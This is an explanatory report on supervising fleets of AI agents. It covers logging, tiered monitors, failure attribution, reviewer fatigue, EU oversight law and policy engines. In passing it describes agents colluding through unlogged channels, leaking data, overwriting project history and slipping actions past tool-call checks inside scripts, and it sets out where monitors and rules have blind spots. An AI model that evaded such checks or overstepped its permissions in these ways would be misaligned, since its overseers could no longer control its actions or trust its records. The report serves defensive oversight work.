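A supervisor that can read an agent's prompts can find an instruction to collude without a probe. A probe is more useful when the instruction or goal came from somewhere the supervisor can't see, for example because an attacker has taken over the agent. A probe needs access to the model's activations, so a company can't use one on a closed model that it reaches only through another firm's interface.

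### What never reaches the log

A perfect record of the channels a supervisor knows about may contain almost no evidence of collusion. In Mohsin and Rahman's committee task, the monitor cannot see the colluders' private channel. In 57% of attempts, no colluder publicly argued for the chosen option before the vote. The study's best detector using public positions caught only 5% of attempts at a 1% false-alarm rate.

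Designers must decide in advance which channels to log, but agents may find others. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents used an unsanctioned message board. Agents can also pass messages through a shared folder, or through the names of the files in it. Tran and colleagues propose denying agents all outside contact by default, then granting permission for a specific destination, type of data and purpose. If this worked, it would stop agents from using channels that nobody had thought to log, but it would not reveal hidden meanings in permitted messages.

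The problem gets harder when agents have different owners. If the courier in the parcel example used its own agent to process the email, the shop's records would end when the email left. *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026) describes the same difficulty for a bank that uses agents to check new clients, where the relevant data is spread across organisations that do not share it. The Cooperative AI Foundation wants to fund methods that can detect collusion from partial observations, ideally while protecting private data.

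Some of the signals above work better than others when the agents have different owners. A graph of messages will have gaps, and few companies are likely to give a competitor their models' activations. Statistical tests of public behaviour, such as prices, can still work. The companies could also share signed records of handovers and withhold the contents until there is an incident to investigate. Tallam's records would suit this arrangement, since anyone can verify them individually and each one refers to related records elsewhere. Both companies would need to use compatible formats and agree beforehand on when an investigator may see the contents.

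Privacy law limits the logs that even a single owner can keep. A log of everything agents read copies the personal data of customers and employees. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires organisations to collect no more personal data than their purpose needs and to keep it no longer than necessary, which is hard to reconcile with recording everything in case it becomes useful. Srikumar and Nguyen want a common log format to include rules on what to record, who may see it and how long to keep it. In the parcel example, a label such as "contains bank details" would reveal the leak without storing the details again.

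Tallam links records cryptographically so that nobody can secretly remove one, but lawful deletion also breaks the links. The operator would have to keep proofs that the deleted records existed, or accept that nobody can check the older part of the log.

### The cost of storage and classification

The imaginary fleet of 1,000 agents from the previous section takes 8.6 million actions a day. If each record took 2 kilobytes, enough for identifiers and a short description, the fleet would produce about 17 gigabytes of records a day. If each record also included 50 kilobytes of text that the model had read, the total would be about 450 gigabytes. Both sizes are assumptions, but under them the text would take up most of the storage.

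Activations take up a lot of space too. The raw activations from Mohsin and Rahman's experiments, which covered several thousand short discussions, come to about 120 gigabytes. A supervisor could calculate the probe's score immediately and discard the activations, but it could not apply a better probe to them later.

Srikumar and Nguyen consider it impractical for a bank to log every model call, reasoning step and exchange between agents. They recommend recording less and concentrating on risky uses, and point to network engineers, who may log only one packet in 1,000. If a fleet's supervisor keeps a random tenth of all records, a chain of three records has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of surviving intact. It would do better to keep every record for a tenth of all tasks, using the task number to select them. It would still miss nine out of ten isolated breaches, so high-risk tasks need complete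 records.

Classifying behaviour in real time adds computing costs. Srikumar and Nguyen report that Anthropic's classifiers for screening model outputs originally added 23% to the cost of running a model, and that the company reduced this to about 1%. It now runs a lightweight check on all traffic and a more compute-intensive analysis only on the small share that the first check flags.

That saving may not carry over to harms that arise between agents. A lightweight check of individual messages would have passed the bank's request for a sector summary, so the request would never have reached the more intensive analysis. A fleet needs a first check that is lightweight but compares agents, for example by looking up which data each has already read.

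### What partial logs can still do

Incomplete records are still useful for an audit. Tallam argues that an investigator with only some of the records can set limits on what could have happened, and that each additional record tightens those limits. This requires every record to make sense on its own and refer to the records around it. The investigator also has to treat whatever a missing record would have shown as unknown, instead of assuming that nothing happened. Without the record of step 2 in the parcel example, an investigator would still know who received the file, which agent attached it and where the gap was.

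Tallam, who works at the company Kamiwaza, tested this on 1,000 synthetic workflows, and the reconstruction never excluded an action that had taken place. But the method depends on the logging system covering every action, because an unlogged action would leave no reference for the investigator to follow.

Reviewing events afterwards even has some advantages, because the reviewer has time for intensive analysis and can combine many runs. The joint structure in Riedl's groups became clear only in pooled data, so a monitor watching one group live would probably have missed it.

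But detection is often easier afterwards because the harm has already happened. When Mohsin and Rahman scored committees after the vote, a simple rule that flagged any vote for the colluders' option reached an AUROC of 0.990. The rule could not be used earlier because it needs the votes. Late detection is less of a problem for a committee, which can vote again, than for the shop, which cannot take back a customer's bank details once the courier has them.

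Delay also lets the damage spread. Srikumar and Nguyen mention an internal agent at Meta that exposed sensitive data for two hours in March 2026 before anyone caught it. In two hours, the imaginary fleet would take 720,000 actions, some of which could build on the original mistake.

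## Reasoning: deciding what is wrong and which agent caused it

In a fleet, AI models have to do most of the reasoning layer's work, so their mistakes determine which cases people ever see.

### Finding 100 harmful actions in a million

Suppose a fleet takes 1,000,000 actions a day and 100 of them are harmful. The supervisor can review the actions in tiers. A monitor that takes little compute, such as a small language model, reads every action. A stronger monitor that takes more compute reads only the actions the first one flagged, and a person reads those the stronger monitor also flags.

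Suppose 100 of a fleet's million actions are harmful, and a cheap monitor catches 95% of the harmful actions and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. It produces 95 correct flags and 9,999 false alarms, so fewer than one flag in 100 is right. This is the base-rate problem, in which harm is so rare that even a small error rate on harmless actions can produce more false alarms than correct flags. For half of its flags to be right, the monitor could wrongly flag only about one harmless action in 10,500.

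The stronger monitor improves this greatly if it keeps 90% of the correct flags and only 2% of the false ones. The last row of the table shows the result if it keeps 40% of the false ones.

| Stage | Harmful actions | Harmless actions | Share that is harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| All actions | 100 | 999,900 | 0.01% |
| After the cheap monitor | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| After a stronger monitor with separate errors | about 85 | about 200 | 30% |
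| After a stronger monitor with shared errors | about 85 | about 4,000 | 2% |

At two minutes a case, one person would need nine and a half hours to read the 285 cases in the third row. Reading those in the last row would take 17 people working eight-hour days. Either way, about 15 harmful actions a day get past the monitors. Five of them never reach the stronger monitor, which is a good reason to set the cheap one to flag too much.

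Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives figures for a working system of this kind, which checks actions by the coding agent Claude Code. A quick first stage outputs only yes or no and errs on the side of blocking. A slower second stage reasons about the actions the first stage flagged. On 10,000 real actions, the second stage cut the false alarm rate from 8.5% to 0.4%. But on 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped, it raised the miss rate from 6.6% to 17%. With so few cases, the true miss rate for the two stages together could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

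At those rates, the imaginary fleet would still produce about 4,000 false alarms a day. Anthropic can tolerate this because most flags never reach a person. The agent receives a refusal and looks for another way to do the task, and the system calls in the user only after three refusals in a row or 20 in a session.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the monitor recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed code change has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Delegation makes consent harder to judge because the delegating agent's instruction replaces the user's and makes the whole task look authorised. Anthropic therefore runs the check when an agent hands over work and again when the results come back.

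### When monitors make the same mistakes

The stronger monitor in the third row is useful because its errors are independent of the cheap monitor's. Before any monitoring, the odds that an action is harmful are 1 to 9,999. A flag from the cheap monitor multiplies those odds by 95 (its 95% catch rate divided by its 1% false-alarm rate). Confirmation from an independent stronger monitor multiplies them by another 45 (90% divided by 2%). If the stronger monitor shares the cheap one's errors and confirms 40% of its false flags, confirmation multiplies the odds by only 2.25 (90% divided by 40%), a twentieth as much.

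Testing the stronger monitor alone would not reveal the problem. A monitor that wrongly flags 2% of all harmless actions can still flag 40% of those that the weaker monitor wrongly flagged. This requires their false alarms to have a correlation of only about 0.27, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical.

Researchers have found higher correlations than that between language models' errors in other tasks. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) tested how well models judged which of two answers was better. The errors of leading models from different companies had an average correlation of 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 between Google's own Gemini models. Choosing a second judge from another company would therefore have helped little. Pairing a leading model with a smaller open one would have helped more, since they shared fewer errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025)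 also found that accurate models shared more errors, but it found that models with the same developer or base architecture did too.

Using a different type of model may not help either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with cheaper, faster "decision models" on grading tasks. The language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors, so passing cases from one type to the other helped little.

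None of these studies tested monitors of agents, so the 0.42 may not apply to them. Still, two monitors built on the same model may well fail together, because they share training data and gaps in knowledge. A message that misleads one will probably mislead the other.

Anthropic's system shows that the overlap need not be total. Its two stages use the same model and nearly the same prompt, yet the slower stage removes about 95% of the quick stage's false alarms. This is probably because the quick stage is deliberately overcautious and doesn't reason, so a little reasoning corrects many of its mistakes. More reasoning is less likely to correct an error that comes from something the model has learned incorrectly.

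Giving monitors different evidence may make them more independent than giving them different models would. Anthropic's monitor sees the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so the agent cannot talk it into approving something. Another monitor could read the agent's reasoning, and ordinary software could check which data each agent has read, so the three checks would tend to fail for different reasons.

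An operator can measure the overlap in false alarms by labelling a sample of the cheap monitor's flags and counting how many of the false ones the stronger monitor keeps. Shared misses are much harder to measure. The cheap monitor passes about 990,000 actions a day, of which five are harmful, so a reviewer picking at random would read nearly 200,000 actions for each harmful one found. The operator can more practically plant known harmful actions and count how many get through, provided the planted actions resemble real ones.

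### Finding the agent responsible

After a joint task fails, the supervisor has to find the agent and the step that caused the failure, which researchers call failure attribution. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin et al., 2025) calls an agent's mistake a *decisive error* if the failed run would have succeeded had the agent acted correctly at that step and the later steps adjusted. If a run contains several decisive errors, the earliest one is treated as the cause.

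Three experts labelled the responsible agent and step in each of 184 failure logs, which came from 127 multi-agent systems that had tried to answer questions using tools such as a web browser. The labelling took 84 hours in total, or about 27 minutes a log, and the experts were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels.

Zhang and colleagues then had GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, look for the errors in three ways: reading the whole log at once, reading it step by step and stopping at the first mistake, and repeatedly narrowing the log to the half it judged to contain the error. The table gives averages over two types of system, with and without access to the correct answer to the original question.

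| Method | Right agent | Exact step |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 20.6% | 11.6% |
| Whole log at once | 53.5% | 8.7% |
| Step by step | 32.1% | 14.2% |
| Repeated halving | 40.5% | 13.6% |

Reading the whole log helps the model compare agents but makes it harder to pinpoint a step, so different methods do best at identifying the agent and the step. Combining these two methods, by choosing the agent first and then searching only its steps, raised step accuracy from 7.9% to 12.3% on the only hand-built system, but the model had to read almost nine times as much text as in a single pass through the log. On the longest logs, of 93 to 130 steps, all three basic methods almost never found the exact step.

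Later results are better but still far from reliable. *DeFA* (2026) reports that the step-by-step method named the right agent in 41% to 47% of the logs and the exact step in 22% to 27%. It came within three steps about 60% of the time, but this is less impressive because many of the logs have at most ten steps. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) reports that AgenTracer, a fairly small model trained for this task, has outperformed larger ones. It also warns that methods can score well by guessing where mistakes usually occur, so it measures only their improvement over such guesses.

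A newer benchmark, Who&When Pro, avoids some of the uncertainty about labels. According to *ReCast* (2026), the benchmark was built by inserting one error into each of many successful runs and keeping the 12,326 that then failed. The cause of each failure is therefore known, but real failures often involve several mistakes. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) tests on 1,750 multi-agent runs and leaves out the benchmark's single-agent runs, because attribution on those is already nearly perfect.

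The definition of a cause also affects which agent gets the blame. In the parcel example, the records agent attached the whole customer file and the mail agent sent it to the courier. Under Zhang and colleagues' rule, which selects the earliest decisive error, the records agent is at fault. *CoEvo-RSI* describes the decisive step as the one at which failure becomes unrecoverable, which would be when the mail agent sent the email. In the bank example, neither agent made a mistake on its own, so a search for the agent at fault would either find none or pick an innocent one. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) responds to this kind of ambiguity with a benchmark in which experts label failures from several perspectives.

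Zhang and colleagues assume that exactly one agent acts at each step. When hundreds of agents in a fleet act at once, the earliest mistake may be hard to identify, and nobody can rerun the fleet with one action corrected. The agents they studied were also not trying to hide what they had done.

Attribution is more reliable when results are combined across many failures. The three methods were often wrong about individual logs, but all of them correctly identified the web-browsing agent as the one that caused the most failures in the hand-built system. Operators of a fleet that repeats similar tasks thousands of times could use combined results to decide which agent to repair. The methods would be a poor basis for penalising an agent after a single failure, since even the best one picked the wrong agent nearly half the time.

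### What reviewing does to reviewers

The cases that remain after the monitors' checks go to a person, who may not judge them well. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) explained why with examples from industrial plants and aircraft. Designers automate what they can and leave the operator to take over when something unusual happens. But operators lose skills they rarely use, and they no longer have a detailed picture of what the plant is doing. Operators who ran a plant by hand sometimes arrived up to half an hour before their shift to build that picture. Bainbridge also cited experiments showing that even highly motivated people can't watch for rare events effectively for more than about half an hour.

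Checking the computer's decisions is no easier. A company installs the computer because it decides faster or better than the operator, then asks the operator to check those decisions. The operator can judge only whether they look acceptable. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in operator training, because their operators get the least practice.

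Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) apply this argument to AI agents in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, writing that "oversight degrades the overseer." A reviewer has to follow an agent's plan, tools and earlier actions, often while doing other work, and they argue that long use of AI weakens the critical thinking this requires. Theirs is a position paper with no experiment of its own. Some of the evidence it cites for lost skills comes from other uses of AI, such as essay writing, or from developers' accounts of their own experience.

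There is more direct evidence that reviewers stop paying attention. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the agent's requests for permission, though most of those requests are probably safe. Anthropic also had a research company hire 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, the company replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, whereas Anthropic's automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests.

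Anthropic used these results to justify a change to its own product. The testers also weren't working on their own code, so they may have been less careful than usual. That might explain the low overall rate, but it doesn't readily explain the decline over a session.

A study of ordinary work found a smaller change. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people as they reviewed code that AI agents had submitted to public projects. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of their reviews to 36.8% in the later half. Comments per review fell by 22% from the first tenth to the last. Over the same months, approval of code written by people fell in those projects, so reviewers were not simply becoming more lenient.

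Yu and colleagues think habituation is the most likely explanation but acknowledge that the agents' code may have improved. Their main evidence against improvement is that reviewers wrote fewer comments. But reviewers would also write fewer comments if there were fewer mistakes, so the study can't distinguish between the two explanations.

The way systems ask for approval makes matters worse. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that user review contributed to the problem in 105 of 290 reports about agents and files. In 80, the user had let the agent proceed without asking. In 31, the request showed a command without making clear how it would affect the files. Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar requests and sometimes skipping the review under time pressure.

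In light of these findings, shared errors between monitors are a more serious problem. A reviewer has reason to keep reading carefully when three cases in ten are real, but if only one in 50 is, the queue starts to resemble the routine requests that the testers stopped reading. Security analysts already face a similar problem. Srikumar and Nguyen report that analysts receive thousands of alerts a day, many of them false, and that 71% experience burnout.

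### Designs that keep people involved

Mitchell and colleagues still want people to oversee agents. They argue that nobody can test a flexible agent in advance against everything it might do, so someone has to judge its actions as they happen. They reject the idea that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines, because a search engine returns a document for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent asks for permission partway through a plan. They welcome better explanations and logs, but point out that tired reviewers may not read them and that the explanations may be wrong. They also don't expect training agents better to remove the need for oversight, partly because training on careless approvals could reward agents for plans that are easy to skim.

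Even Anthropic recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems. Its results are better evidence against asking people about every command than against asking them at all.

Agents can ask people for approval less often if people approve a whole plan at once. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of its requests for individual permissions. The rejections may often concern taste rather than safety, but they suggest that people do read plans. However, Mitchell and colleagues note that experienced developers tend to assume the agent will do what its plan describes. A separate check, such as a rule in the policy layer, has to confirm that it does.

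Another way is to involve people only when an action looks risky. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), this is the only approach claimed to offer both low fatigue and high security, but no product had adopted it by May 2026. Anthropic's auto mode comes close, although it usually refuses a risky action instead of asking a person about it.

Mitchell and colleagues also propose changes to the reviewer's job:

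- Reviewers record their own view before they see the agent's recommendation.
- They take regular breaks and rotate between tasks.
- They do not benefit from the work they approve.
- They regularly do the underlying work without AI, so that they keep the skills to judge it. Bainbridge similarly suggested that operators control the plant by hand for part of each shift, or practise on a simulator.

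An organisation can test whether its reviewers are paying attention by planting errors in their queue. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends planting seriously wrong proposals that are blocked from taking effect, and tracking how quickly and how often reviewers reject proposals. If reviewers approve everything, the agent has more autonomy than the organisation states in its policy. Ten planted cases a day would add only about 20 minutes to the queue of 285.

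Bainbridge warned that deliberately making a computer fail more often would cause operators to distrust it. Telling reviewers that the tests exist and revealing each one afterwards should reduce that risk. Mitchell and colleagues add that measuring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, which managers could misuse to judge performance. Most of their proposals come from research on earlier kinds of automation, so it is unclear how much those proposals would improve the review of agents.

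### The legal duty in the EU

The EU's AI Act requires that people be able to effectively oversee AI systems it classes as high-risk. In Mitchell and colleagues' summary, overseers must be able to notice anomalies, stay alert to their tendency to trust the system too much, and interpret its outputs. They must also be able to intervene, and to disregard, override or reverse those outputs.

That summary doesn't require a person to approve every action, so a tiered system might comply if the people at the top could understand the cases they received and stop the agents involved. Their oversight would be harder to call effective if 98% of those cases were false alarms.

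The classification depends on what a system is used for, not on how many agents it contains. It covers uses in fields such as employment, education, migration and access to essential services, so it could include a fleet that screens job applicants but probably not one that only writes ordinary business software.

The duty does not apply yet. It was due to take effect for these uses on 2 August 2026, but in July the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed it. The regulation cites delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities' procedures. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, the new dates are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in these fields and 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI built into products that EU safety law already regulates.

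## Policy: rules that check an action against what came before

The policy layer consists of rules, written in advance, about what agents must not do. These rules can settle some decisions without a monitor's guess or a reviewer's attention. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) gives typical examples: a ban on payments above a certain amount, a list of tools an agent may use, and a requirement to ask the user before deleting anything. Such rules depend only on the proposed action and at most one fact from earlier in the session. The bank's agents would have complied with all of them. To catch that breach, a rule has to depend on earlier actions, including those of another agent.

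### A rule as a function

Kaptein and colleagues write a policy as a function with four inputs:

π(A, P, s*, Σ) → [0, 1]

- A is the agent, along with registered facts about it such as its owner, purpose and risk class.
- P is the agent's execution path so far.
- s* is the action it proposes to take next. Only the type and the input exist at this point, because the action has not yet produced an output.
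- Σ is the shared governance state, which holds facts about the whole fleet that no single path contains.

The function returns the probability that the action would break the rule. It has to be deterministic, meaning the same inputs always give the same result.

In practice, most rules return only 0 or 1. One of the paper's examples returns 1 if a high-risk agent tries to send something outside the organisation and its path contains no human approval. Other rules return values in between. The example rule against data leaks divides the sensitivity level of the most sensitive data read so far by the highest level on the scale. An email to an outsider scores 0.6 if the agent has read data at level 3 of 5, and 0 if it has read only public data, which is level 0.

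This method is crude because it gives a high score to every email an agent sends to an outsider after opening a confidential file, even if the email has nothing to do with the file. *Bounded Agents* (2026) compares the method with a rule that looks up whether the proposed action and an earlier one form a forbidden pair. Neither approach traces which data ended up in which message.

The engine that applies the rules can keep a few running values, such as the highest sensitivity level and whether a person has given approval, and update them after every step instead of rereading the whole path. Three of the eight example rules depend only on the agent's registration, so the engine can check them once, before a task starts. One of these checks that the agent's definition still matches the registered version, although an agent's behaviour can change while its definition stays the same.

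### Permissions and prompts

Ordinary access control is a special case of this function, with most of the inputs ignored:

π = 0 if agent A may take this type of action, and 1 otherwise

Access control is real enforcement, since an agent without permission to send email cannot send any. But its decisions don't depend on the agent's earlier steps, the contents of the action or the shared state. An agent with permission to read the customer database and send email can therefore email the database to a stranger.

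Some permission systems also consider circumstances such as the device or time of day. However, Tallam points out that common policy engines evaluate each request separately and keep no record of earlier ones. An engineer could attach a history to every request, but another component would have to store it. Raghav, Pandi and colleagues (2026) add in *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* that these systems assume software takes predictable steps. Their proposed engine can attach duties to an approval, such as recording evidence or consulting a person.

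An instruction in a prompt does not fit the function, because nothing checks the action that the model proposes. "Never email customer data without approval" becomes part of the text that the model processes and makes some actions less likely. Suppose an agent would leak data in 1% of tasks and the instruction reduces this to 0.1%. Over 10,000 tasks, the expected number of leaks falls from 100 to 10. That reduction is well worth having, but the instruction does not block the remaining ten.

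Enforcement requires a component between a proposed action and its execution. *Agentao* (Jin, Jiao and Tong, 2026) describes a program for running agents in which the model proposes an action and the host application decides whether to run it. Kaptein and colleagues distinguish enforced compliance, where no action can avoid the check, from voluntary compliance, where the agent asks for the check and could skip it. In the commercial product they describe, agents call the engine before each step, so the product enforces compliance only if the surrounding software makes that call unavoidable.

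### The information barrier as a rule

The rule for the bank returns 1 if Σ shows that the agent has read data from one side of the barrier and the proposed action involves the other side. Otherwise it returns 0.

| Proposed action | What Σ contains beforehand | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Advisory agent opens the deal file | Nothing relevant | 0 |
| Advisory agent asks the trading agent for a sector summary | Advisory agent has read advisory-side data | 1 |

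The engine refuses the request, so the trading agent never queries the desk's records. This rule is better than forbidding all contact between the two agents, because an advisory agent with no deal file open can still ask for a summary. But it also blocks harmless requests from an agent with a deal file open, such as a question about public share prices.

The bank might prefer to allow the request and check the trading agent's query instead. As written, the rule would return 0 for that query, because the trading agent has read nothing from the advisory side. The bank would have to extend the rule to follow the delegation record back to the agent that made the request.

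Waiting for the summary to come back would be too late, because the function scores only an action's type and input, and the summary is the output of a delegation. The engine could restrict what the advisory agent did next, but the agent would already hold both kinds of information. Kaptein and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has settled what a delegated task should report back to the requesting agent. They want it to report at least the highest sensitivity level reached and any barrier labels.

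The rule also works only if Σ is up to date. In the product they describe, changes take time to reach every part of the system, and they concede that it may miss violations when many agents act at once. If Σ took 100 milliseconds to update and the advisory agent sent its request 50 milliseconds after opening the file, the second row of the table would also score 0. The bank could make each agent wait until the update was complete, but this would slow the agents' work.

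Finally, someone has to label the data. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* concludes that the value of such checks depends as much on what the record contains as on what the rule language can express. If the trading desk's records had no label, even the extended rule would let the query through.

### Combining several rules

An action may be subject to many rules. Kaptein and colleagues combine their scores into one:

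v = 1 − ∏(1 − π_j)

The symbol ∏ multiplies the terms for all the rules together. If one rule gives 0.2 and another 0.1, then v = 1 − 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.28. The value v is supposed to be the probability that the action breaks at least one rule.

The formula is correct only if the two violations are independent. The true probability would be 0.2 if every action that broke the second rule also broke the first, and 0.3 if no action could break both. An organisation that blocks everything above 0.25 would therefore block this action without knowing whether its true risk was above the limit.

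The uncertainty grows with the number of rules. Fifty rules that each return 0.02 give a combined score of 0.64, but the true probability could be anything from 0.02 to 1. The combined score is especially likely to mislead when rules overlap. If a rule about customer data and a rule about bank details both return 0.5 because of the same attachment, the formula gives 0.75, even though only one thing might be wrong. Kaptein and colleagues recognise that many low scores can add up to block an action that no single rule would block. They recommend first running a new rule in a mode that records its results without blocking anything.

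This problem doesn't arise for rules that return only 0 or 1, because the combined score is 1 whenever any rule returns 1. For other rules, an organisation could avoid it by giving each rule its own limit instead of combining the scores.

### A budget for violations

An engine that blocked everything would prevent all violations and make the fleet useless. Kaptein and colleagues therefore set a goal for the fleet as a whole:

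maximise E[total useful work] while E[total violation score] ≤ B

E is the expected value, or long-run average, and B is the organisation's risk budget. The total sums one score per task. A budget of 0.1 means the organisation accepts an average of 0.1 violating tasks among those running at any moment.

Suppose 1,000 tasks are running and each has a 0.0001 chance of a violation. The expected number is 0.1, which exactly meets the budget. But the total risk could take very different forms:

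| | Independent failures | Fully correlated failures |
|---|---|---|
| Expected violations | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Chance of at least one | about 9.5% | 0.01% |
| Chance of 1,000 at once | practically zero | 0.01% |

Expected values add up the same way whether or not the failures are related, so both columns count the same against the budget. This matters a great deal if the organisation could repair one deleted database but not 1,000, though it may not matter if each violation carries a fixed fine. Agents that run on the same model or read the same misleading document could plausibly fail together, so a real fleet probably lies somewhere between the two columns.

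A second limit would help, such as a requirement that the chance of more than ten violations at once stay below 0.001%. The independent fleet would pass easily, and the correlated one would fail. But the organisation would need to know how failures cluster, which scores for individual tasks do not show. It could estimate this by giving many agents the same misleading document in a test and counting how many fail.

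The budget also covers only the tasks running at any one moment. If tasks take ten minutes on average, this fleet completes 144,000 a day, with about 14 expected violations, even though it stays within its budget of 0.1 the whole time.

Another problem is that the paper scores a task by its last step. The leak rule returns 0 for any step that sends nothing outside, so an agent could email sensitive data with a score of 0.6, save a note and finish, and the task would add nothing to the total. Using the highest score along the path would fix this. However, a task that the engine stops at a score of 1 seems to count as a full violation, even though the engine prevented the harm.

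The scores would also have to be real probabilities, but the product the paper describes treats them as measures of severity, because nobody yet has enough labelled examples to calibrate them. Checking a claimed risk of 0.0001 would take about 100,000 labelled tasks just to find ten violations. The paper also leaves open which tasks to stop when the budget runs out.

*A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution* (2026) also aims to maximise useful work within set limits, but it requires every proposed path to satisfy the constraints, so completing many tasks safely cannot make up for one that breaks the rules. This requirement suits actions an organisation would never accept, while a budget is better for minor violations that would be hard to eliminate.

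### Where to put the checks

Kaptein and colleagues want the engine to check an action before an agent takes it. If the agents belong to an outside company, an organisation may receive only their logs and so have to check the actions afterwards.

Tallam divides an agent's work into seven points where a supervisor could intervene. The table applies them to the earlier example of the late parcel, in which a customer's bank details reached a courier.

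| Point | What a check could do |
|---|---|
| Forming a plan | Reject a plan that sends customer data to an outsider |
| Retrieving information | Let the records agent fetch only the order details |
| Choosing a tool | Decide whether the mail agent may email this courier |
| Filling in the tool's inputs | Remove the bank details from the attachment |
| Carrying out the action | Refuse to send the email |
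| Receiving the result | Inspect the courier's reply before an agent reads it |
| Recording the action | Confirm that the record is complete |

Refusing the email is the last chance to stop the leak. Earlier checks prevent wasted work, and a check on retrieval also keeps the bank details from reaching an agent that doesn't need them. According to Tallam, the plan is the most valuable point to check, but few of the programs that run agents make it available. Nearly all allow a check when the agent calls a tool.

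In this architecture, one component makes each decision using the full history, and the organisation's existing systems for networks, identities, devices and data carry it out. Tallam argues that if those four systems decided separately, each could approve its own part of an action that nobody had authorised as a whole. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a survey, divides the available methods into four groups: writing the policy, tracking identity and delegation, checking actions, and controlling where data goes next.

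If the deciding component stops working, the organisation has to halt its agents or let them run unchecked. Kaptein and colleagues recommend halting them wherever the rules are a legal requirement.

Checks on tool calls can also miss actions inside a script. If an agent writes a script and runs it as one step, the engine detects the script starting but not the individual actions it contains. *ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by placing the checks in the core of the operating system, which handles every program that starts and every file or network connection that a program opens. If a rule requires tests before code is committed to a project, the system can block a commit inside a script as well as a direct one. It also sends the agent a message explaining which rule the agent broke and what to do about it.

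On a benchmark based on rules from real projects, ActPlane resolved 2.0 to 3.2 times as many violations as each of four alternatives. One of the alternatives also worked inside the operating system but gave the agent no explanation, so the explanations seem to account for a good part of the gain. The checks slowed agents' work by 1.9% and a demanding software build by up to 8.4%. The checks do not cover file contents, so they could stop the mail agent from connecting to the courier but could not find bank details in an attachment.

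### A language for rules

Organisations need a way to write rules that software can apply. Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, offer a small language for this. Each rule names an event that triggers it, a condition to check and a response. One example covers money transfers:

```
rule @inspect_transfer
trigger Transfer
check !is_to_family_member
enforce user_inspection
end
```

The exclamation mark means "not". When the agent is about to transfer money to someone outside the family, the software pauses and asks the user. The software could instead stop the task, take a preset action or have the model reconsider. A programmer has to write the code that decides who counts as a family member.

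Wang and colleagues tested their rules in three settings:

| Agent | Result with hand-written rules |
|---|---|
| Coding agent, 750 risky instructions | Rules flagged 333 of the 422 programs it tried to run |
| Robot, ten kinds of hazard | Hazardous tasks completed fell to zero, from as high as 79% for one kind |
| Self-driving system, eight traffic scenarios | Obeyed the law in every run |

The paper reports that the rules caught over 90% of unsafe programs, but 333 out of 422 is 79%. The share rises to 91% without two categories in which the agent's code did not contain the intended flaw. The rules flagged only 3 of 25 programs with a side-channel weakness, which reveals secrets indirectly, for example through timing. The researchers themselves inspected the flagged programs and let 58 run because they judged those harmless.

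The robot completed 54.3% of safe tasks with the rules and 58.6% without them, so the rules reduced the number it completed by about one-fourteenth. Checking a rule's condition took only one to three milliseconds.

These results show that rules work well against known dangers. The researchers wrote the rules from descriptions of the risks in the test sets, so the tests provide little evidence about dangers that nobody has described. The coding results also depend on a person carefully inspecting every flagged program, but real users tend to approve almost everything. The rule language works on one agent's path and has no shared governance state. To enforce the information barrier, a programmer could write a condition that looks up a fleet-wide record, but would have to build that record separately.

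### Who writes the rules

Zheng and colleagues studied the written instructions for coding agents in 64 popular software projects. They found 1,361 rules and sorted them by what a supervisor would need in order to check them. An AI model did most of the sorting, and people reviewed a sample of 100 statements.

| What a check needs | Share of rules |
|---|---|
| Judgement about reasoning or style | 17% |
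| The contents of a file | 38% |
| A single event, such as a command | 29% |
| Several events, in order or linked by data | 16% |

Only about one in six of these projects' rules depends on earlier events, so simple checks can handle a large share of them. But 81% of the projects had at least one rule that depends on earlier events. The proportion of such rules may be quite different in a bank, where many rules concern who has already seen what.

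Writing the rules precisely is a bigger obstacle. Only 26% of the rules that software could check were complete as written. For example, a policy engine can't enforce "Run the full test suite before committing" until somebody specifies which command runs the tests. Among rules that depend on several events, 95% needed this kind of detail. A compliance department that writes one fixed set of rules for every team will therefore miss most of the detail those rules need.

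Zheng and colleagues let the agents fill in the details of the rules, because an agent working on a project already knows which command runs its tests. A person or another authority can load rules before the agent starts, and these take precedence. The agent can add restrictions but cannot weaken the preloaded rules. The agent's own additions help only if it is trying to comply. In a separate test on 361 personal-assistant tasks, an AI model wrote safety rules before each task began, and these prevented 74% of the unsafe behaviour seen without them.

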